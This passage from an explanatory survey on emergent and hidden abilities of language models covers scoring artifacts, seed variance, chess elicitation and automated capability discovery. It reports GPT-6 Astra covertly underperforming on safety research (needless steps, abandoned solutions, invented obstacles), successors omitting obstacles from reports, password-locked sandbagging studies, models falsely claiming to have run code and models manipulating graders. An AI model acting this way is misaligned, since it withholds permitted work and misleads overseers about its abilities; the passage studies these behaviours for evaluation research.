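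Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. Wei shows one in the loss itself, on a task where the model converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Berti and colleagues list three more tasks with jumps under partial credit: an altered form of arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from French to English. The translation result is the weakest of these because it relies on BLEU, a score based on the runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself a sharp measure. A translation that shares no four-word run with the reference can score zero, however many shorter runs match.

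Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since the model only has to pick one option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows slowly with model size, while the test shows only whether that score has passed a threshold. The answer to a single question therefore changes suddenly from wrong to right. But MMLU averages over about 14,000 questions, and the average jumps only if many of them pass their thresholds at nearly the same model size, which scoring alone doesn't explain.

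### Plotting ability against loss

Size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore plots test scores against pretraining loss. For the paper, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests.

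Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and only then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues summarise the pattern as

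score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so with a fixed amount of training text, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. That would account for the pattern Wei and colleagues saw.

#### Is this another effect of scoring?

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement means little.

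Their example uses questions with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always answers A has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of 25% has a score of 0.75, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 indicates that a model can do so, and the models scored below 0.75 only at the threshold.

The argument also weakens part of the case that sudden jumps are a mirage. Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in the LaMDA family disappear by using the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks involved, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

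The results are good evidence that progress on some tests has a definite starting point, but not that it comes in a leap, because scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Du and colleagues didn't try continuous measures on GSM8K. Mathematics problems take several steps and only the final answer is scored, so the pᵏ effect could account for two of the four thresholds.

The flat stretch may also be misleading. According to Berti and colleagues, scores on easy and hard questions can follow opposite curves as models grow, which makes overall performance look stagnant. The value 2.2 applies only to this mix of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities.

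#### Thresholds that don't depend on the score

Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) with a much sharper threshold. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. If the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar threshold appeared as the models grew. Both thresholds showed up in the loss, so an all-or-nothing score can't have caused them.

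Some thresholds follow from the design of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty, so not every jump comes from scoring. The result doesn't show how many of the abilities people care about have such a threshold, and it applies to the number of layers, not total size.

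### How much of it is in-context learning?

In many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected, including arithmetic and MMLU, the prompt contained a few solved examples. A model could do well only if it could learn from these examples, so a jump in its score might come from better in-context learning rather than a new skill such as arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of these, on Hindu mythology, mainly tests memory, and the other tests the grammar of sentences with invented words, which requires knowledge of language more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning accounts for most of the supposed reasoning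 abilities, and that tuning a model to follow instructions raises its scores without giving it real reasoning ability.

If they are right, the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue are largely one general ability that shows up in many tests. That makes the list less mysterious but leaves open whether in-context learning itself arrives suddenly. In the study by Olsson and colleagues, one measure of it rose abruptly during training, and this did not require a large model. Doing a task from examples relies largely on different attention heads, so the result may not apply to that.

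Berti and colleagues think newer models have made these findings less relevant. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI o3's 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. The newer models do solve problems without examples. But many developers now train their models directly on mathematics and other checkable tasks, so high scores are weak evidence about which abilities appeared without targeted training in the models that Lu and colleagues tested.

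### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most graphs of ability against model size show only one training run at each size, so a reader can't tell whether a larger model did better because of its size or because of a lucky random seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck matters. They trained small transformers to add two numbers. The models wrote the digits of the answer from last to first, as people do on paper, and had markers to help them line up the digits. They were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on longer ones, with 40. The team trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their random seeds.

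At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. At one size, the most common result jumped from failure to success, like the jump in a graph of an emergent ability. The average score over all the models rose much more gradually. The share of models that got more than 20% of the sums right also rose much more gradually for the most part, as did the average score of those models.

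#### How a gradual change looks like a jump

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a failed run scores 2% and a successful run scores 90%, and that a larger model is simply more likely to succeed:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 11% |
| Twice as large | 35% | 33% |
| Four times | 65% | 59% |
| Eight times | 90% | 81% |

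The averages in the last column rise steadily. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size will see only scores of 2% or 90%, never 33% or 59%. In 71% of cases its graph will show one clean jump, most often between the second and third sizes but sometimes earlier or later. In another 25% the line will go up and then back down. The jump is real, in the sense that one model can do the task and the next smaller one can't, but its location is partly due to chance.

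Zhao and colleagues found such accidents in their own data. In a second task, models had to count from one number to another. With the same training data and settings, the scores at successive sizes showed a sharp jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the runs comparable, because the starting values it produces in a small model have no meaningful relation to those in a larger one.

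In the counting task, the average score fell at first and later recovered as the researchers made the models wider. It fell because fewer models succeeded for a while, though the successful ones kept improving throughout.

#### What was abrupt for every seed

Across all the runs, highly successful addition models did appear abruptly, once the networks had three layers or, when the researchers varied the width, two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, models with one layer never managed sequences much longer than those in training, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take such points to mark the minimum capacity a model needs to learn the task, though success became usual only at larger sizes. A single run at each size would probably have missed the minimum and made the task seem to need a bigger model than it did.

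All-or-nothing scoring did not produce the two groups. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any one token in each answer and averaged it over the test. One badly predicted digit raises this measure a lot, but the measure changes continuously with the model's predictions, and the models still fell into two groups.

#### Does this happen in real language models?

Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values, and trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU's training set.

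When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, some copies stayed near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. Once the share was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. All copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least about 25% when the share was only 10%.

The researchers also saw the split at 10% when they measured loss on the correct answers. According to a statistical test for more than one peak, chance would produce such a pattern less than one time in a thousand. The copies' loss on their training text formed a single smooth peak, so general differences in how well they had trained don't explain the split.

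This demonstration is weaker than the one with addition. Guessing would score 25%, so most of the difference between the two groups comes from the ability to give a valid answer at all, rather than from knowledge of the subjects. The copies also began with the same lower layers, taken from a model that had already learned the exam format. The experiment shows that a real language model can split this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

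Prompt format was probably not the main cause of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. Their models did far better from the start on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts.

In a third experiment, on grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives a proper English question. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, though sometimes it was the wrong one. With six layers, most of the 80 models got everything right and some got everything wrong. With three layers, most scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

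The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied fill part of the remaining gap, because they learned from ordinary text and the timing of their abilities also varied with the random seed. Their jumps appeared in the probability of the correct token. This measure is continuous, but a graph of it hides early progress, because when the loss on a token falls from 7 to 5, its probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

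Random variation may also explain why large surveys don't find jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a survey by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of public results, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. Sun and Wang take this as evidence that abilities emerge gradually, but a trend fitted to thousands of models would look gradual even if each model had either fully learned a skill or not learned it at all.

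### Which kinds of suddenness survive

The findings conflict less than the titles of the papers do, because each one tests a different meaning of "sudden".

| Finding | What it argues against | What can still be sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit smooths many jumps (Schaeffer and colleagues) | A jump in perfect answers proves a jump in the underlying skill | The usefulness of an answer that must be entirely right |
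| Some scores leave chance at a certain loss (Du and colleagues) | The threshold belongs to a number of parameters | The start of progress, though not the progress that follows |
| Most of the jumps need examples in the prompt (Lu and colleagues) | Each test reveals a separate new ability | The arrival of in-context learning itself |
| Runs with different seeds split into two groups (Zhao and colleagues) | One run per size can locate a threshold | What an individual model can do, and the size at which success first becomes possible |

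The original graphs suggested that every model of a given kind gains an ability at a fixed size. Of the meanings of "suddenly", this one has held up worst. It is true of some artificial tasks, where a network with too few layers can't succeed. Nobody has run the experiment needed to show it for the abilities of large chat models, because that would require training a very expensive model many times. When Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, the cause might have been small gains on many steps, a threshold in what the model had learned, or a lucky training run. Scores from one model of each generation are consistent with all three explanations.

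## Can training for dialogue hide an ability the model already has?

A low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out what the model can do, and dialogue tuning can be part of the reason. Graphs of ability against model size show such a score as a lack of ability. The best-known example of dialogue tuning hiding an ability is chess.

### Chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation, so it continues whatever text it receives. Within days people found that it played good chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) describes giving the model the record of a game in standard notation, with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and letting it predict the next move. Over a few thousand moves it never made an illegal one. GPT-4, OpenAI's best chat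 model at the time, could not finish a game against him without breaking the rules.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, so a lead of 400 points means about 0.91. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated the models' ratings from games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program that he set to various reduced strengths. His post *Debunking the Chessboard* gives these results:

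| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | continues text | 439 | 16% | about 1750 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | about 1300 to 1370 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 (older) | continues text | 52 | 98% | too few legal games |

The 16% figure overstates how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct broke the rules. In 53 of its 70 faulty games, it wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. In nearly all of these games it was playing Black and losing badly, so writing this amounted to resigning. Without these games and other notation errors, the figure falls to 1.4%. GPT-4's errors were mostly real rule violations.

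Acher concluded that chat training makes a model worse at chess, but his comparison doesn't establish this. GPT-4 may have had different training data, and it received the moves as separate chat messages instead of one continuous record. Text-davinci-003 could hardly play at all, even though it was not a chat model.

#### Recovering the skill with a better prompt

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish on its easiest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the models generally played poorly, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the one surprising exception. A summary of Dynomight's post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, adds that there were 13 models and that the gap between pretrained and chat versions was much smaller in other companies' model families than in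 OpenAI's. This is evidence that chat tuning was not the whole explanation. One reader objected that Dynomight had given the pretrained models instructions, which is not how people normally prompt them.

Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes how Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a request and a good reply, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own, which puts a game record directly before the answer. Three examples are too few to teach a model chess, and the repeated moves contain no new information, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill, which an ordinary chat prompt did not bring out.

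The prompt probably matters so much because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next move, not for winning. When Carlini played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct brought out its own king. That is one of the worst replies, but people often play it in joke games.

Carlini also gave the model chess puzzles preceded by either the real game that led to the position or a legal but absurd series of moves that ended in the same position. The model did only half as well after the absurd moves. It may have taken the game for one between weak players and predicted weak moves, or it may have lost track of the board. Acher's results count somewhat against the second explanation, since the model still completed 71 of 73 games legally when they began with random moves.

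#### Chess in the training data

The skill was less surprising than it seemed in 2023. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in the standard notation, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The games had therefore been filtered for quality, whereas Rogers and Luccioni, who used ChatGPT's chess as an example, supposed that OpenAI had just collected whatever games were online.

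The disclosure concerns GPT-4, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably learned from a similar collection, since it plays at close to 1800. If so, its chess was hardly an untargeted ability. GPT-4's poor play in conversation is what needs explaining, since its training data included strong games.

#### Current models

Chat models apparently still play chess poorly under some conditions. *ChessBench* (2026) describes the best current models as novices that sometimes make illegal moves. It reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, or 73% when the prompt listed the legal moves. Claude wrote the report in July 2026 from a benchmark's data, and an AI-written summary is a weak source. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with Acher's games, in which over 99% of moves by GPT-4, a much older model, were legal, so the test format probably explains part of the low rate.

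### How much elicitation adds

Dynomight's work with GPT-4o is an example of elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. The main methods are better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such methods on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

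gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the power needed to train a model that does equally well without the method. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

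| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of test | the same |
| A scaffold in which copies of the model share the work | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
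| Writing 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| InstructGPT's tuning | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | the same |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other teams' published results and don't have much confidence in any single one. The gains, including InstructGPT's, are also specific to certain tasks. The figures are now partly out of date, because developers have since built some of the methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, into training.

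Newer results can still be large. For instance, removing Gemma 3's refusal direction made the model detect injected concepts about six times as often. ChessBench's jump from 8% to 73% looks even bigger, but it may not be elicitation.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary. By this standard, Dynomight's prompt revealed a skill that GPT-4o already had, while the list of legal moves given to Claude supplied part of the skill.

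### Hiding a skill and trying to recover it

Researchers rarely know what a model could do with an ideal prompt, so they can't tell how much of its ability they have failed to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a coding model gave answers like those of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, unless the prompt contained the password. The team then tried to recover the skill without the password. Since they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of the skill each method recovered.

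For tasks that need a long answer, such as writing a program, fine-tuning repeatedly on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others too, even when the team had locked them with different passwords.

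Recovery was harder under three conditions:

- **Poor examples.** When the team fine-tuned on answers from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password. More examples did not close the gap.
- **Too few successes to reward.** Without any good answers, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and so produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.
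- **Skills hidden from the start.** In a simple artificial task, the team compared small models that had learned with the password from the beginning with models locked after training. Models that had learned with the password from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but they did unlock in the end.

Poor examples are a particular problem for very capable models. If a model can do something better than any person, nobody can write the high-quality examples that made recovery easy. Developers could use examples from an earlier model, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, but Greenblatt and colleagues think their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions from such tests.

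Skills that become hidden by accident may also be harder to recover than these were. The team had trained most of the models to do the task well when given the password, which made the skill unusually prominent, and they did nothing to make it resist fine-tuning.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train locked models that makes them harder to unlock. According to its summary, fine-tuning still worked best for unlocking them. Putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, as did writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Steering the model by changing its internal activations was not effective.

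### Telling a revealed skill from a new one

When fine-tuning raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along or may have just learned it. One way to tell is to measure how much the model had to take in from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this amount as

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It adds up how much worse the model was along the way than at the end.

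To illustrate the measure, suppose two models take a multiple-choice test with four options. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per question. After training on 100 questions, both have a loss of 0.1 bits on each new question.

- The first model already knows the subject and needs only one example to see what kind of answer is wanted. Its loss is 2 bits on the first question and 0.1 on each of the other 99, a total of 11.9. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves 1.9 bits.
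- The second model has to learn the subject. Its loss falls evenly from 2 bits on the first question to 0.1 on the last, a total of 105. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves 95 bits.

The models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took in 50 times as much information.

A single example can have a large effect because it can show a model which of several possible tasks to do. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. A model that can add may still need to see one example to know that the questioner wants a number.

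In experiments with open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, when fine-tuning revealed a skill the model already had, each further example added less information than the one before, whereas when it taught a new skill, the information per token rose at first. When the researchers limited how many parameters training could change, performance on revealed skills began to suffer once the model had to store about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, compared with more than 1 bit for taught skills. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand meant that fine-tuning on a later task revealed a skill instead of teaching one, and it cut the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100.

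*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Donoway and others, shows that a small change to a model can be enough to bring out a latent ability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

Part of such a quick improvement may come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer. Their measure also depends on the training method. They have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning, where researchers disagree most about whether training reveals abilities or teaches them.

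#### Using the difference to find hidden behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a test for unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour but let the training change only a small, random share of the parameters it would normally adjust. A model that already had the behaviour should pick it up much more easily than one that did not.

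Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, for instance, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Kane and colleagues did not see this behaviour with their ordinary test prompts, and other researchers had found prompts that trigger it only through a large search. When Kane's team trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the false claims reached 64% of their level under unrestricted training. Two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%.

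The test does not require anyone to know the triggering prompt, but someone still has to guess which behaviour to look for. It also concerns a model's tendencies more than its abilities. The difference disappears if the training can change too large or too small a share of the parameters. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

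On 4 November 2026, OpenAI described a model that had performed below its ability, although nobody had set out to hide that ability. In August, OpenAI researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was performing badly on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress on a project for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

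OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, reports that the code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like research on making AI safe and the other like research on making it more capable. OpenAI graded the work against a checklist hidden from the model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

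Open refusals explain only a little of this, as the gap shows when OpenAI leaves out successive groups of runs:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning states an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning contains even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row links the poor work to ethical doubts but doesn't prove that the doubts caused it. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half, which also suggests excessive caution. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra tried to conceal its abilities or influence decisions about its release, though OpenAI could not rule out motives that don't appear in the written reasoning.

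The gap grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, from close to zero early on to 6 points. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that stage tended to rate responses that secretly gave less help above those that helped fully or openly refused. OpenAI could not confirm that this grader caused the gap.

Another experiment by OpenAI gives the best evidence that Astra could have done the work. The company measured how fine-tuning on one dataset changes a model's weights, then subtracted those changes from the finished Astra. The altered model completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared, even though the subtraction had not taught it anything about safety research.

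The problem is not clearly solved in OpenAI's next models. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

### What a low score can show

Simple tests underestimated both GPT-4's chess and Astra's safety research, though for different reasons. An outsider often can't tell what caused a low score. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 stopped naming authors whom Opus 4.7 had recognised, it could have lost the ability or learned to decline.

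How much anyone should conclude from a low score depends on how likely the test was to bring out the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model can do something dangerous, and that a simple test would reveal the ability 60% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is still

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

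If fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. Evaluators rarely know how often fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability. Researchers can estimate this rate using password-locked models, but only for skills they have hidden in a particular way, and the rate may be lower for a model that recognises it is being tested.

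## How are unlisted abilities searched for, and how is a find checked?

Several of the abilities described so far went untested until someone came across them, because nobody had thought to test for them. Developers and outside researchers have a few ways to look for such abilities, and all of them produce false finds as well as real ones.

### Why a fixed list of tests falls short

A test measures the skill its author had in mind. Anthropic could have tested Claude Opus 4.7 on every mathematics and programming benchmark without learning that it could identify Kelsey Piper as the writer of a 125-word text, because none of those benchmarks includes questions about authorship. Such questions are easy to add once somebody thinks of them, but benchmarks miss the things their creators don't think to include, which Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call "unknown unknowns" in *Automated Capability Discovery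 via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*.

A benchmark can also miss concepts within its own subject. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. A concept counts as a gap if it belongs to the benchmark's subject but the questions hardly ever activate it. The team tried this on five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks, and found both neglected concepts and concepts that the models handled badly. A tester can use the results to decide where to write new questions, but would still have to run those questions to see how the model responds.

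### Longer lists and curious experts

One remedy is to test models on a much longer list of tasks. For BIG-Bench, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine. Scores rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped. BIG-Bench worked as a search tool because nobody had to guess beforehand which tasks would show these jumps, though all-or-nothing scoring later turned out to explain many of them. However, no set of questions written in advance would have shown that GPT-4 could run a chemistry experiment once Boiko's team had connected it to a robot.

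Experts can instead explore a model freely and follow up whatever looks odd. Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* describes how Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. The result was a crude unicorn. Bubeck took the poor quality as evidence that GPT-4 had not copied the drawing from the internet. That is a fair argument against a straight copy, but GPT-4's training data could still have included TikZ code for horses and horns.

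Bubeck and his colleagues tried an early version of GPT-4 on many other tasks, including composing a short tune, and judged its performance similar to that of people. The computer scientist Colin Raffel cautions that when a larger model succeeds at a task a smaller one failed, it may be because the larger model understands the request better, and that researchers can't yet distinguish this from an improvement in the skill itself.

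Experts probe a model deeply when they know where to look. Anthropic's team spent several weeks with Claude Mythos Preview because it had already reached the top of most security tests. Without such a hint, experts tend to look in or near their own fields, and they often don't count their failed attempts.

### One model tests another

Lu and colleagues hand the exploring to a language model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of itself. The procedure is a loop:

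1. **Look at past tasks.** The program keeps an archive, which starts with trivial tasks such as repeating a greeting. In each round it shows the scientist a random sample.
2. **Propose a new kind of task.** The scientist writes Python code with several specific problems, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. A program does the scoring if there is one right answer, and GPT-4o acts as judge if there isn't. The scientist also checks its code for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject.
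3. **Discard repeats.** The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist drops the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" beside them.
4. **Test the subject several times.** Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. The task joins the archive, and the loop starts again.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, debugging and legal interpretation. The scientist then wrote a report that sorted the results by group and highlighted those it considered surprising. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle (a puzzle about who lives in which house) that the researchers could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace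 "dog".

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the scoring. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with human judgement at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two shares: how many of the answers that the judge accepted were right according to people, and how many of the right answers it accepted. If these were 82% and 90%, for example, F1 would be

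2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) = 0.86

The judge was slightly too generous, and agreement was weakest on very difficult tasks. This is a drawback in a search tool, because surprising successes are most likely on hard tasks.

Lu and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, although the model didn't notice that the task contradicts itself when read literally. The task gives three views of an object and asks the model to describe it. The front view shows a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, which makes the object 7 units tall, but the side view is 5 units tall. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid and gave it a height of 3 units and a total height of 5.

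Which tasks are found depends heavily on which model acts as the scientist and invents them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups. Many were more abstract, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. GPT-4o's own search had not explored many of these kinds of task, and it was far from finished after 5,000 rounds, since about 20% of its proposals were still new.

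The experiments covered only text tasks with a single request and a single answer, so they could not have revealed an ability like exploit writing, which requires a model to run programs and learn from the results. People still chose better highlights than those in the automatic report. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests.

#### Successors

Later systems give up some of this freedom to get more reliable results. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide one field into skills, then focuses on the skills whose results should be most informative. For mathematics, it used 78 skills and more than 8,500 tasks. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for failures and uses only questions with checkable answers, because an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can make a good model look bad. This restriction removes many false finds,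 but it also excludes imaginative tasks like the echo language.

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) change the models as well as the tasks. Their system merges the weights of existing models, adds random variation and keeps the new models that solve tasks others can't. A larger model keeps writing new tasks, and the system removes those that no model can solve. The team measures coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly.

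Groups of eight evolved models beat a single, larger model by 10.2% on average. Most of that advantage comes from having eight attempts instead of one. The gain was 2.0% against an ordinary model of the same size that also had eight attempts. The system finds complementary skills that nobody specified, but the improvement is small so far.

### What users find

The widest search begins after release. Within days of getting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, users found that it played good chess. Piper discovered author recognition because she kept repeating her own test, and OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra's weak safety research while trying to get work done. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects similar stories from researchers, some about models that subtly manipulated the people grading them. Developers can also look for patterns in their usage records, which outsiders can't see.

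Users try things that no tester would think of, but they mostly try what they need. They may report little about a skill that few people want or that people would rather use unnoticed. Users who do report an ability also rarely record how often the model fails at it. If the ability is dangerous, they discover it after release, too late for the developer to withhold the model.

### Five rival explanations

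A surprising success may have a more ordinary explanation than an unlisted ability, and an investigator can rule out such explanations roughly in this order. Checking the prompt comes before searching the training data because there is little point in searching the data for an answer that was in the prompt.

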